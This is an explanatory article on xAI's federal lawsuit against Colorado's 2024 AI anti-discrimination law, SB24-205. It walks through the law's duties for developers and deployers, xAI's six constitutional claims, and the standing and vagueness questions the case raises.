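# xAI v. Weiser: the federal lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI anti-discrimination law (SB24-205)

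## What is the lawsuit, and how did it come about?

*xAI v. Weiser* is a federal lawsuit over Senate Bill 24-205 (SB24-205), a 2024 Colorado law on discrimination by artificial intelligence. xAI, which develops the Grok language model, filed it on 9 April 2026 in the US District Court for the District of Colorado against Philip Weiser, the state's Attorney General. The company asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and to bar Weiser from enforcing it against xAI. The law would have required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take care that their systems did not discriminate unlawfully, but it never took effect. In April 2026 the two sides agreed to halt enforcement, and in May the state enacted a narrower law, SB 26-189, which replaces SB24-205 from 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the case is open and no judge has ruled on any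 of xAI's claims.

Little has happened in court since the spring. As of mid-November, the docket in *xAI v. Weiser*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's public database of civil rights cases, shows no answer from Colorado and no motion for an injunction. xAI must file that motion within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under the new law. The rules were still an interim draft on 26 October, when the US Chamber of Commerce objected to them in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

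### The parties

xAI is a Nevada company with its principal place of business in Palo Alto, California, and no office in Colorado. It is a subsidiary of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, according to HR Dive (2026), a news site for personnel managers. Its main product, Grok, is a large language model: a program that learns patterns from a great deal of text and then generates text in reply to a user's request. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the document that opened the case, the company describes two ways of selling it. Anyone can use the Grok chatbot through a website or an app, while businesses and government bodies buy versions that can search their files and automate their tasks. xAI has customers of both sorts in Colorado. Among the things professionals can do with Grok, it lists screening résumés, processing mortgage documents and drafting hospital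 discharge summaries. The company wants the model to be "maximally truth-seeking", and its central grievance is that Colorado would force it to build the state's views on race and fairness into Grok instead.

xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, so the target is the office and not the man. The Constitution largely shields a state from private lawsuits in federal court, but since *Ex parte Young*, a Supreme Court decision of 1908, a plaintiff can ask a federal court to stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. Weiser was the natural defendant, because SB24-205 gave the Attorney General alone the power to enforce it, and the power to write rules under it as well. An order against him would bind his successors. Nor did xAI have to break the law first. Federal courts will hear such a challenge from a plaintiff who faces a credible threat of enforcement, and xAI argued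 that it faced one because the act directed Weiser to enforce it and he had not disclaimed any intention of doing so.

Colorado has not yet presented its side to the court. Weiser's answer, the document in which a defendant admits or denies each allegation, was due on 12 June 2026, but on 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended the deadlines at the parties' request. xAI's claims about Grok and the cost of complying with the act are therefore allegations that nobody has yet tested with evidence. Chung handles the preliminary steps in the case, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico presides over it. The US Justice Department joined on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government, in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, described this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit the states' power to regulate AI.

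### The law before the lawsuit

SB24-205 was introduced in the General Assembly, Colorado's legislature, on 10 April 2024, less than a month before the session ended. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. Democrats in the legislature promoted it as the country's first comprehensive AI law, according to *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), a report by the Colorado public radio station KUNC. They said it set guardrails against discrimination for businesses that use AI to decide on loans, jobs, insurance policies and school admissions.

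xAI objects that the legislature put neither findings nor a statement of purpose into the act. One can still reconstruct much of the case for it from the way it works. A person whom a scoring system turns down for a flat or a job rarely sees the score, and has no way to find out how the system scored everyone else. Ordinary discrimination law depends heavily on such people to notice the harm and complain. SB24-205 instead put a duty of care on companies in advance. It put that duty on both the developer and the business using the system, and each of them holds knowledge that the other lacks: the developer knows what data went into the system and how it performed in tests, while the business knows who applied and who got in. Developers also had to pass some of their knowledge on. Then there is scale. One recruiter's prejudice affects one employer's applicants, but a fault in a widely sold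 model recurs at every employer that buys it.

People had already begun to bring complaints of this kind to court, and xAI cites several of the cases to show that algorithmic bias is a controversial subject. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff alleges that a company's AI system produced discriminatory hiring decisions; *Louis v. SafeRent* concerned a program that screens tenants; and *Huskey v. State Farm* concerned a fraud-detection algorithm that, the plaintiffs said, put black policyholders through extra paperwork and delay. The act's supporters can use these cases at least as well, as examples of the problem the act addressed, though allegations in three lawsuits cannot show how common the problem is.

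Polis signed the act "with reservations". He was concerned that rules that differ from state to state could hamper innovation and deter competition. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, had given similar warnings. He also wrote that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He urged legislators to re-examine that choice before the act took effect, which was then scheduled for 1 February 2026.

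In June 2024 Polis, Weiser and Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who had introduced the bill, announced in a joint letter that they intended to revise the law and minimise its unintended consequences. They also wrote that they meant Colorado's action to signal to federal policymakers that the states wanted a national framework for AI, not to create one of fifty separate frameworks.

A year later the General Assembly had not amended the act. On 5 May 2025 Polis and Weiser, together with US Senator Michael Bennet, two of Colorado's US representatives and the mayor of Denver, asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. On 5 August Weiser called the act "really problematic" and said it needed fixing. Polis called a special session that month. Legislators introduced a bill to replace most of SB24-205 with a light set of transparency rules, but the version they passed only moved the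 act's starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

Polis convened a working group in October 2025, and on 17 March 2026 it proposed removing the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination and narrowing what developers had to disclose. No legislator had introduced the proposal by 9 April. The session was to end in the second week of May, which left the legislature about five weeks to act before the June date when xAI sued. xAI could also expect sympathy from the federal government, since a presidential executive order of December 2025 had criticised the Colorado act by name.

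xAI makes much of this history, and some of it is awkward for the state, whose lawyers would have to defend a law that their own chief had called problematic. It is weaker support for the constitutional claims. In the passages that xAI quotes, Polis and Weiser worry about innovation, competition and a patchwork of state rules, and Polis about the missing element of intent; neither of them calls the act unconstitutional. Weiser also announced in December 2025 that he would challenge the executive order if the federal government used it to withhold money from Colorado because of the act.

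### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Polis's remark about intent rests on the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact, which matters throughout the case. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face harms one protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if no one intended to discriminate.

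Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to choose whom to interview, and 100 men and 100 women apply. The tool has no information about anyone's sex, but it marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. It selects 50 men and 30 women, because more of the women had taken time off to raise children. The women's selection rate (30%) divided by the men's (50%) is 0.6. Under guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counted as evidence of disparate impact. Even then, an employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicants can reply that another method would work as well and do less harm.

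The employer might respond by dropping the rule about gaps and giving everyone a work test. If the tool then selects 45 men and 42 women, the ratio rises to about 0.93, and nobody's sex has affected a score. Or the employer might keep the rule and add points to every woman's score until the numbers match, which is disparate treatment of the men. xAI warns that developers under SB24-205 might overcorrect in roughly this way and cause the discrimination the act was supposed to prevent. A defender of the act can answer that changing the test, as in the first option, is also a remedy.

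SB24-205 covered both forms with the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Polis was right that this reached unintended harm, but it departed less from existing law than his statement suggests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, has allowed disparate-impact claims since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and the Workday case includes one.

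### How closely a court examines a law

When someone claims that a law violates free speech or equal protection, a court must decide how good the state's reasons must be. The hardest test is strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. In a speech case, the law must also be the least restrictive means of serving that interest. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that single out speech for its content and to laws that classify people by race.

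Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. In speech cases, it generally applies to laws that burden expression regardless of its content. The law must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, but it need not be the least restrictive way to serve that interest. Courts review ordinary business regulation under the much milder rational-basis test, which a law passes if it has some rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

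xAI argues that strict scrutiny applies to its two speech claims and to its equal protection claim, and that SB24-205 would fail the speech claims even under intermediate scrutiny. The choice of test could decide these claims almost by itself. If a court saw the duty to prevent discrimination as a rule about business conduct and not about speech, Colorado's task on that claim would become much easier.

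### What xAI asked for

xAI asks for a declaratory judgment that the act is unconstitutional. Such a judgment formally states the parties' legal position but does not itself order anyone to do anything. The company also wants a permanent injunction, a court order granted at the end of a case to a plaintiff who has won. An official who disobeys an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court. The one xAI seeks would protect only xAI, so even a complete victory would not directly stop Colorado from enforcing the act against other developers. The company asks for its costs and lawyers' fees, but no damages.

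A preliminary injunction comes much earlier and stops enforcement while the court decides the case. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that no later remedy could repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In speech cases, a plaintiff who is likely to win tends to meet the other requirements too, because courts regard even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable. At this stage the court only predicts who will win, and its final judgment may differ.

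xAI's complaint contains six counts, each a separate legal ground for striking the act down:

1. **First Amendment, duty of care:** the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination forces xAI to change what Grok expresses, limits what users can receive, and favours some content and viewpoints over others.
2. **First Amendment, disclosure:** the act compels xAI to speak about how it tests for bias and reduces it.
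3. **Commerce Clause, extraterritorial reach:** Colorado is regulating transactions that take place wholly in other states.
4. **Commerce Clause, undue burden:** the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds any benefit to Colorado.
5. **Due process:** the act's main terms are too vague to give fair notice, and they invite arbitrary enforcement.
6. **Equal protection:** the act penalises some discrimination but exempts the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

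## What did SB24-205 require of developers and deployers?

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but it set different recordkeeping and notice requirements for each. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* delayed the act in 2025 without changing those requirements.

As an example of how the two lists fit together, suppose a non-bank mortgage company with 200 employees, the deployer, buys a model from a software firm, the developer. The model uses an applicant's credit record and bank statements to score the risk of default, and a loan officer turns down nearly everyone who scores below a cut-off. The model gives lower scores to people with short American credit records, so recent immigrants tend to score worse than other applicants.

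### Which decisions and systems the act covered

The law's definitions build on one another, starting with the consequential decision, which was one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer received something, or on its cost or terms. A consumer was any individual resident in Colorado. The decision had to concern one of eight fields: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Refusing someone a mortgage therefore counted, as did offering it at a higher rate.

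The law defined a substantial factor as something an AI system generated that helped make a consequential decision and could alter the outcome. The mortgage company's score qualifies even though a loan officer makes the decision, because a different score could have led to a different answer. The definition also covered any use of an AI system to generate content, a prediction or a recommendation about a consumer that was used as a basis for a consequential decision. Read alone, that clause has no obvious minimum, so a two-line summary of an applicant's file might qualify. xAI objects that the clause makes the word "substantial" meaningless.

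A high-risk AI system was one that, when deployed, made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The label depended on how the system was used, not on how powerful the model was. The same general-purpose model could be high-risk when a mortgage company used it to evaluate loan applications but not when a florist used it to write advertisements.

The law excluded some systems from the label because of what their makers intended them to do. These included systems for "a narrow procedural task", such as, presumably, checking that an application has all its pages, and systems for detecting patterns in past decisions, so long as nobody intended them to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. The law also excluded eighteen listed technologies, among them spreadsheets, spam filters, video games and chatbots that give information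 under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. A listed technology lost its exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, so the list removed little that the main definition had covered. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, suggests that the bill's sponsor probably included the list for clarity and to head off complaints that the bill was too broad.

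### What counted as algorithmic discrimination

The act defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system resulted in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured a person or group on the basis of a protected characteristic. It named twelve: age, colour, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex and veteran status. It also covered any other classification that state or federal law protects.

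A lot depends on the word "unlawful", which the Colorado General Assembly did not define. On a narrow reading, a difference in results counted as algorithmic discrimination only if some other law already forbade it. Rice and colleagues tentatively favor this reading because the word may show that the sponsor meant to confirm that civil rights law applies to AI, not to extend that law. On that reading, the lower scores of immigrants in the mortgage example would not be enough to show discrimination. If a short credit record predicts default, and no less harmful measure would predict it as well, the lender may have a lawful justification, and then there is no algorithmic discrimination. This is difficult for the software firm, which would have to form a view on such questions before any court had looked at its product, possibly in several of the eight fields.

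The definition excluded self-testing, in which a company ran a system solely to find, reduce or prevent discrimination, or to check that it was complying with the law. It also excluded private clubs that are not open to the public. The last exclusion, which xAI challenged on equal protection grounds, was the diversity exception. It covered a developer or deployer that offered, licensed or used a high-risk system for the "sole purpose" of widening a pool of applicants, customers or participants, in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

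xAI's summary of the act quotes the exception without the words "sole purpose", which makes the exception look wider than it was. On a strict reading, a company that used AI to reach under-represented customers partly because it wanted their business might not have qualified. The word "pool" also limits the exception. The mortgage company could have used AI to find neighbourhoods from which few people apply and to send invitations there. Adding points to immigrants' scores when deciding who gets a loan fits the wording less easily, because that affects who is approved rather than who applies. But someone who gets a loan becomes a customer, so one could argue that approving more immigrants expands the customer pool. No court has had to choose between these readings.

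The exception also applied only under the act. Another clause preserved every right and claim available under other law, so if the company's outreach broke a federal civil rights statute, the people it harmed could still sue under that statute.

### What developers owed

A developer was anyone doing business in Colorado who built an AI system or who intentionally and substantially modified one. A modification counted if it was deliberate and created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The mortgage company could therefore have become a developer if it retrained the model on its own past loans and those loans reflected a bias. Changes a system made by continuing to learn after its release did not count if the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation covered them.

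The developer of a high-risk system had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. This duty covered only risks arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses". If a mortgage company bought a model for lending and then used it to choose staff, the developer would not have had to guard against bias in the hiring.

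Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, so a developer that met it would not be in breach even if its system discriminated. xAI points out that a careless developer could breach the duty even if nobody had yet suffered discrimination. Rice and colleagues contrast the standard with bills in California and the District of Columbia that would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination outright. They expect that enforcers would have judged a company's efforts against the circumstances and the standards of its industry.

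Apart from this general duty, the developer had to give deployers, and other developers of the system, documents that covered:

- the system's purpose, intended outputs and benefits, its reasonably foreseeable uses, and any uses known to be harmful or inappropriate;
- the types of training data, in a high-level summary, and how the developer had examined its data sources for suitability and possible bias;
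- the system's known or foreseeable limitations, including risks of algorithmic discrimination;
- how the developer had evaluated the system before release, both for performance and for mitigation of algorithmic discrimination, and what it had done to reduce the risks;
- how to use the system, how not to use it, and how a person should monitor it when it contributes to a consequential decision.

The developer also had to give the deployer anything else the deployer needed to comply with its own duties and, where feasible, the material for an impact assessment, such as a model card (a short standard description of a model and its tests). In the example, the software firm would have had to warn the mortgage company that the model penalises short credit records and that this may disfavour immigrants, and to describe any steps it had taken to address the problem. The firm would not have had to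 write these documents for a system that only it used.

Developers had to publish a shorter statement, on their website or in a public inventory, summarising the types of high-risk system they offered and how they managed the risks of algorithmic discrimination. They had to keep the statement accurate and update it within 90 days of intentionally and substantially modifying any of those systems.

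A developer had to issue a warning if it discovered through its own testing and analysis that a system already in use had caused, or was "reasonably likely to have caused", algorithmic discrimination. The same duty applied if a deployer sent it a credible report that the system had caused such discrimination. The developer had to disclose the known or foreseeable risks to the Attorney General and to all known deployers and other developers of the system, without unreasonable delay and within 90 days. At one point in its complaint, xAI describes the trigger as discrimination that is reasonably likely "to occur", but the act refers to harm that has probably already happened.

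Industry groups objected to this duty more than to most others. According to Rice and colleagues, they argued that a developer is badly placed to discover what happens inside its customers' businesses. It was also unclear whether a developer had to report a biased result for one person, or only a pattern across a group. The act did not require a deployer to tell the developer about discrimination it had found. If the mortgage company reported the problem to the Attorney General, as the act required, but to no one else, the software firm and the other lenders using its model might not have learned of it.

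Finally, the Attorney General could demand the documents that the developer prepared for deployers, and the developer had 90 days to hand them over. These documents were exempt from disclosure under the state's open records law. The developer could mark them as containing trade secrets, and handing them over did not waive attorney-client privilege.

### What deployers owed

xAI maintains that it is not a deployer, so only the developer's duties are at issue in the lawsuit, although the complaint does mention impact assessments and risk-management policies among the act's demands. Those demands fell on deployers. They still mattered to a developer, because its customers could not have met them without its documents.

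The deployer's duty of care resembled the developer's but was not limited to intended and contracted uses. It makes sense for the mortgage company to answer for an unusual use of the model, since it chose that use.

To carry out the duty, the company needed a risk-management policy and programme that set out the principles, processes and staff it used to identify, document and reduce the risks. It had to review and update the programme regularly. The programme had to be reasonable given the company's size, the nature of its systems, and the sensitivity and volume of its data. It also had to be reasonable when compared with a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

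The company also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification. It had to record, as far as it reasonably could, the system's purpose, its input data and outputs, how the company measured performance, whether there was a foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and what the company had done about it, what it told consumers, and how it monitored the system in use. It had to keep these records for at least three years after it last used the system. An assessment completed for another law counted if it was reasonably similar, and one assessment could cover a set of comparable systems. The company also had to review each system every year to ensure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination.

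The act let each company choose its own method for that review, so long as it documented the result. New York City's Local Law 144, which Rice and colleagues use as a comparison, mandates specific auditing practices, and critics have attacked it for requiring undeveloped or unsuitable measures. Civil society groups argued that Colorado's approach gave companies too much room to declare their own systems fair. The mortgage company, for example, could have compared how often immigrants and others get loans, or compared default rates among people with the same score, and the two measures might have given different results.

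Consumers encountered the act mostly through notices. Before making a decision, the mortgage company had to tell each applicant that it was using a high-risk system, what the system was for and what kind of decision was involved. It also had to describe the system in plain language, give its contact details and, if it applied, explain the right under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of profiling.

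An applicant who was turned down was owed considerably more:

1. **An explanation.** The company had to state the principal reason or reasons for the refusal, how and how far the AI system had contributed, what type of data the system had processed, and where the data came from.
2. **A correction.** The applicant could correct wrong personal data that the system had processed. If the credit record included someone else's debt, this was the moment to find out.
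3. **An appeal.** The applicant could appeal, with human review if that was technically feasible. The exception was for cases in which an appeal was not in the applicant's own interest, for example because delay might endanger life or safety. It is hard to see how that would apply to a mortgage.

The second and third steps are of little use without the first, because people can hardly dispute data they do not know about. The company had to provide all of this information in plain language, in every language it normally used with consumers, and in a form that people with disabilities could use.

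The company had to post a summary on its website of its high-risk systems, how it managed the risks and, "in detail", the information it collected and used. If it discovered that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the Attorney General. The Attorney General could also demand the company's risk-management policy, impact assessments and related records, under the same confidentiality terms as a developer's documents.

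### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

One duty also covered AI systems that were not high-risk. Any developer or deployer that offered an AI system intended to interact with consumers had to ensure that each consumer was told it was an AI system. The rule would have applied to a chatbot that answered questions about opening hours on the mortgage company's website, even if the chatbot had no role in loan decisions. No notice was required where a reasonable person would find it obvious that the system was AI. A chatbot with a human name and a photograph would presumably have needed a notice.

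### Provisions that softened the act

The most valuable protection for companies was a presumption of reasonable care. If the Attorney General sued a developer, the court would have presumed that the developer had used reasonable care, provided it had complied with its section of the act and any further rules the Attorney General had made. Deployers had an equivalent presumption. Read literally, this condition is circular, because the section includes the duty of care itself. Rice and colleagues take it to mean the other duties in the section, which is surely the sensible reading. On that reading, a software firm that had written its documents, published its statement and sent its warnings would have started from a strong position. The Attorney General could still have rebutted the presumption, for instance with emails showing that the firm knew of a serious bias and sold the model unchanged.

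The law also gave companies an affirmative defence, a way to escape liability even if they had broken it. A company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. A company that waited for the Attorney General to find the violation could not use this defence. The mortgage company, for example, would have a defence if its own review showed that its refusal letters left out the source of the data, it corrected them, and it otherwise followed a suitable framework.

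The defence's framework condition was stricter than some summaries suggest. The act listed the NIST framework and the ISO standard as alternatives for the deployer's risk programme, but joined them with "and" in the defence, so a company relying on those two would apparently have had to follow both. The company could instead rely on another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or on one that the Attorney General had designated.

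Small deployers were exempt from the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and the website statement. To qualify, a business had to have fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees, use the system as the developer intended, and pass on to consumers any suitable impact assessment from the developer. It also could not use its own data to train the system, either initially or as the system continued to learn. The mortgage company was too big to qualify. A ten-person brokerage might have qualified, but would still have owed applicants reasonable care, notices, explanations and appeals. Small developers had no such exemption, so a start-up with three employees had to meet the same documentation requirements as xAI.

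In its documents, public statement and warnings, a developer could withhold trade secrets, legally protected information and information that would create a security risk. Deployers could withhold trade secrets and legally protected information, but they had to tell the consumer they were doing so and give a basis for it. The software firm could thus have withheld the exact weight its software gave to a short credit record. The act did not specify how much the firm could leave out before the documents became useless to the lender.

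Under one clause, the act imposed no obligation that "adversely affects the rights or freedoms of a person", expressly including freedom of speech and of the press under the First Amendment and the state constitution. Colorado could cite this clause against xAI's speech claims, arguing that the act never required anything the First Amendment forbids. I would not expect that argument to win the case, because a court would have to decide what the First Amendment forbids here, which is the point in dispute, before it could apply the clause. The clause also gave companies poor guidance on compliance because it did not identify any duty they could ignore. Anyone relying on an exemption in that part of the act also had to prove that it applied.

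Some businesses were largely outside the act because other regulators supervise them. Insurers counted as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurers' use of data and algorithms. A bank or credit union counted as compliant if regulators examined it under published guidance that was at least as strict as the act and required it to audit its high-risk systems regularly and mitigate discrimination. This is why the lender in the example is not a bank. The act also exempted systems that a federal agency had approved, certain health-care recommendations, and much federal government work, though not federal systems used in decisions about jobs or housing.

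### Enforcement and penalties

Only the Attorney General could enforce SB24-205. Colorado's district attorneys, who can normally bring consumer-protection cases too, could not enforce it, and private individuals had no right to sue over a violation. If the mortgage company turned down an applicant without giving the required explanation, the applicant could complain to the Attorney General but could not sue the company for the omission. The applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the company could not use the act's presumption or affirmative defence in that lawsuit.

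A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, subject to the penalties of the state's general consumer-protection law. xAI gives the penalty as $20,000 per violation. In the text that FindLaw publishes, $20,000 is the maximum, and each consumer or transaction involved counts as a separate violation. If the mortgage company refused 400 Colorado applicants and explained none of its decisions, the maximum would be 400 × $20,000, or $8 million. The maximum for a violation against an elderly person is $50,000. Both maximums date from 2019, when the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* raised them from $2,000 and $10,000. It is less clear how to count a developer's violations. If the software firm left a known risk out of one document, that might count as one violation, for a single transaction with one lender, or as a separate violation for every applicant the lender went on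 to score.

The act allowed but did not require the Attorney General to make rules, which could have settled some of these points. His office began a consultation in 2024 by publishing the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado's Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024). The department asked whether the definition of "substantial factor" was clear enough, what else companies should have to do to earn the presumption of reasonable care, whether the trade-secret exception was sufficient, and which other risk frameworks it should recognise. Weiser later said he would not enforce the act until he had finished making the rules (Rice, 2026, *SB 189*), and the legislature replaced the act before he had done so.

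## Did the law cover Grok, and was it clear enough to follow?

Before a court could weigh xAI's constitutional arguments, the company had to show standing, meaning that SB24-205 threatened it in particular. To do so, xAI asserts that the law plainly covered Grok. But in Count V, its due process claim, it also asserts that nobody could tell what the law covered. Colorado's lawyers would surely contrast the two claims.

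### Suing before anyone enforces the law

The leading case on suing before a law is enforced is *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group wanted to put up a billboard accusing an Ohio congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, and Ohio law made it a crime to knowingly tell certain lies about candidates. The Supreme Court let the group sue without first risking prosecution. Under the Court's test, the plaintiff must intend to do something in which it arguably has a constitutional interest, the law must arguably prohibit it, and the threat of enforcement must be credible. The group maintained that its billboard was true and therefore legal, but the Court did not require it to say that it planned to break the law.

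xAI quotes the "arguably" part of this test. It also cites *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), in which booksellers challenged a new law on displaying sexual material where children could see it, and the Court saw no reason to assume that Virginia would leave the law unenforced. The threat of enforcement is the easy part for xAI, and Weiser's later statement that he would finish his rules first only postponed it.

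xAI's own intentions are less clear, because it never says outright that it would defy the law. It says that complying would mean changing Grok in ways it objects to, and that it fears enforcement if it does not comply. A court would probably accept that, especially since the cost of complying can itself count as an injury. The remaining question is whether the act even arguably applied to Grok.

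### Was Grok a high-risk system?

xAI was a developer on any reading, because it builds AI and has customers in Colorado. Whether Grok was high-risk is harder, since the label depended on whether a system made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. xAI alleges that people and businesses use Grok in just this way. How convincing that is depends on which version of Grok one has in mind.

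The public chatbot is the weaker case. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibits the chatbot's users from making "high-stakes automated decisions" about people, and lists credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, legal and medical decisions as examples. These terms took effect the day after the company sued, but an earlier version had the same clause in February 2025, so xAI did not write the ban for the lawsuit.

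xAI sells four products for businesses: Grok Business, Grok Enterprise, Grok for Government, and the xAI API, which gives customers access to the model. It points out that its enterprise terms do not expressly ban high-stakes automated decisions. The terms require customers to follow its acceptable use policy, which requires them to obey the law and not to harm people. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), the version that took effect that January, fits this description. xAI also alleges that businesses in health care and legal services already use these products "to assist in decision-making in vital areas". It says it helps financial firms automate case handling, including whether consumers get refunds, and is signing up customers in lending, insurance and housing.

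Some of these allegations support coverage less than they seem to. xAI mentions its work for federal agencies, but the act exempted most systems that the federal government acquires. A refund is not obviously a decision about access to a financial service or its terms. The act also treated insurers and the developers of their AI systems as compliant if the state's separate insurance rules applied. The remaining allegations, about health care, legal services, lending and housing, are enough to make coverage at least arguable.

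xAI does not, however, name a single customer that has used Grok to make a consequential decision about a Colorado resident. At the start of a case a court takes general allegations of this kind as true. A company that asks for a preliminary injunction has to back them up, and xAI would then need something like a sworn statement about a Colorado clinic or lender and what it does with Grok. If the allegations are accurate, that should not be difficult.

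xAI gives no reasons for its position that it is not a deployer. The position makes sense if its customers run Grok themselves and xAI only supplies it. It would be harder to maintain if xAI operated a system that decided refund claims on a bank's behalf and those decisions fell within the act. Disclaiming the role has a price as well, because xAI can hardly complain of an injury from duties that only deployers owed.

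### Did an exclusion take Grok back out?

xAI does not discuss the act's exclusion for chatbots in its complaint. The exclusion would have done little to take Grok out of the act, because a chatbot had to stay out of consequential decisions and also have a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content, as the law firm ZwillGen reads it too.

It is also doubtful whether Grok had the policy the act required. The 2025 policy prohibits illegal activity and harming people but does not use the word "discriminatory". Colorado could answer that a ban on harm was enough because the act called for a ban on discriminatory *or* harmful content, but a cautious lawyer would not have relied on that reading.

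Restricting the duty of care to "intended and contracted uses" did more to limit xAI's exposure. Suppose a landlord pastes twenty rental applications into the public chatbot and lets it pick the tenant. The landlord has broken xAI's terms, and xAI could argue with some force that it neither intended nor contracted for this use. It could not make that argument if a property company bought Grok Enterprise to rank applicants.

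A landlord who asks the chatbot to summarise each application, reads the summaries and then chooses a tenant falls between these two cases. xAI's terms prohibit *automated* decisions, and here a person decides. The summaries might still count as a substantial factor under the act. xAI also could not easily call this use unintended, because it lists screening and summarising résumés among the things Grok can do for human resources staff.

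At several points xAI ignores these limits when describing its exposure. It asserts that it would be subject to the act merely because it is a developer and its system affects a decision about a Colorado resident, however unforeseeable the discrimination. But the duty of care covered only "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks. The documentation requirements went somewhat further, since a developer had to describe a system's foreseeable uses and any uses it knew to be harmful, including ones that its contracts forbade. Having to document those uses did not make the developer liable for whatever other people did with a chatbot.

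The contracts have changed since xAI sued. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the new name of Grok's developer, took effect on 14 August. It applies to businesses as well as consumers, and it now includes the ban on high-stakes automated decisions. A customer agreement that xAI used binds businesses to the policy "as it may be updated from time to time", so the ban probably applies to existing customers with that agreement.

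What the ban means for them is less certain. It appears in a list of ways of "not complying with laws or regulations", so one could read it as covering only automated decisions that are already unlawful. If it also covers lawful decisions, xAI has forbidden some of the uses on which it bases its standing. Courts judge standing by the facts on the day a plaintiff sues, so the change does not defeat the case retroactively, but it could embarrass xAI in a later motion. The ban also matters under the replacement law, SB 26-189, which excludes chatbots and similar technology if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and a use policy forbids using their output that way.

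### When is a law too vague?

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids laws so unclear that people cannot reasonably follow them. xAI takes its test from *United States v. Williams* (2008), under which a law is too vague if it does not give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it has so few standards that it invites seriously discriminatory enforcement.

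Courts have been less generous to challengers than these words suggest. In *Williams* the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on offering or soliciting child pornography. It also upheld the main ordinance in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), another case that xAI cites, although the ordinance banned any noise that "tends to disturb" a school in session. Under *Williams*, a law is vague when one cannot say what it prohibits. Difficulty in determining whether someone did what a law prohibits is a separate problem that arises under almost every law.

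Colorado has not answered Count V, but its lawyers would almost certainly begin with *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). A village required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop argued that it could not tell which of its pipes and clips the rule covered. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation because businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act and can often ask the regulator what a rule means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. SB24-205 was a civil law about commercial products, and the Attorney General had the power to clarify it through rules.

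### The terms xAI calls vague

xAI's vagueness argument is weakest against the terms reasonable care and reasonable foreseeability. xAI objects that the act does not define them, but most of the rules that have long required drivers, doctors and manufacturers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm don't define them either. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal provision as vague but said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to real conduct.

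Drivers know roughly what reasonable care requires because courts have decided many cases about driving, but developers have no similar body of decisions from which to judge how much testing for bias is enough. xAI asks at what point its efforts would satisfy the duty. But courts have applied negligence law to new technologies before, and they did not wait for precedents about cars before applying it to motorists. The act also gave developers a more definite route, because those that met the documentation duties and any rules started with a presumption in their favour.

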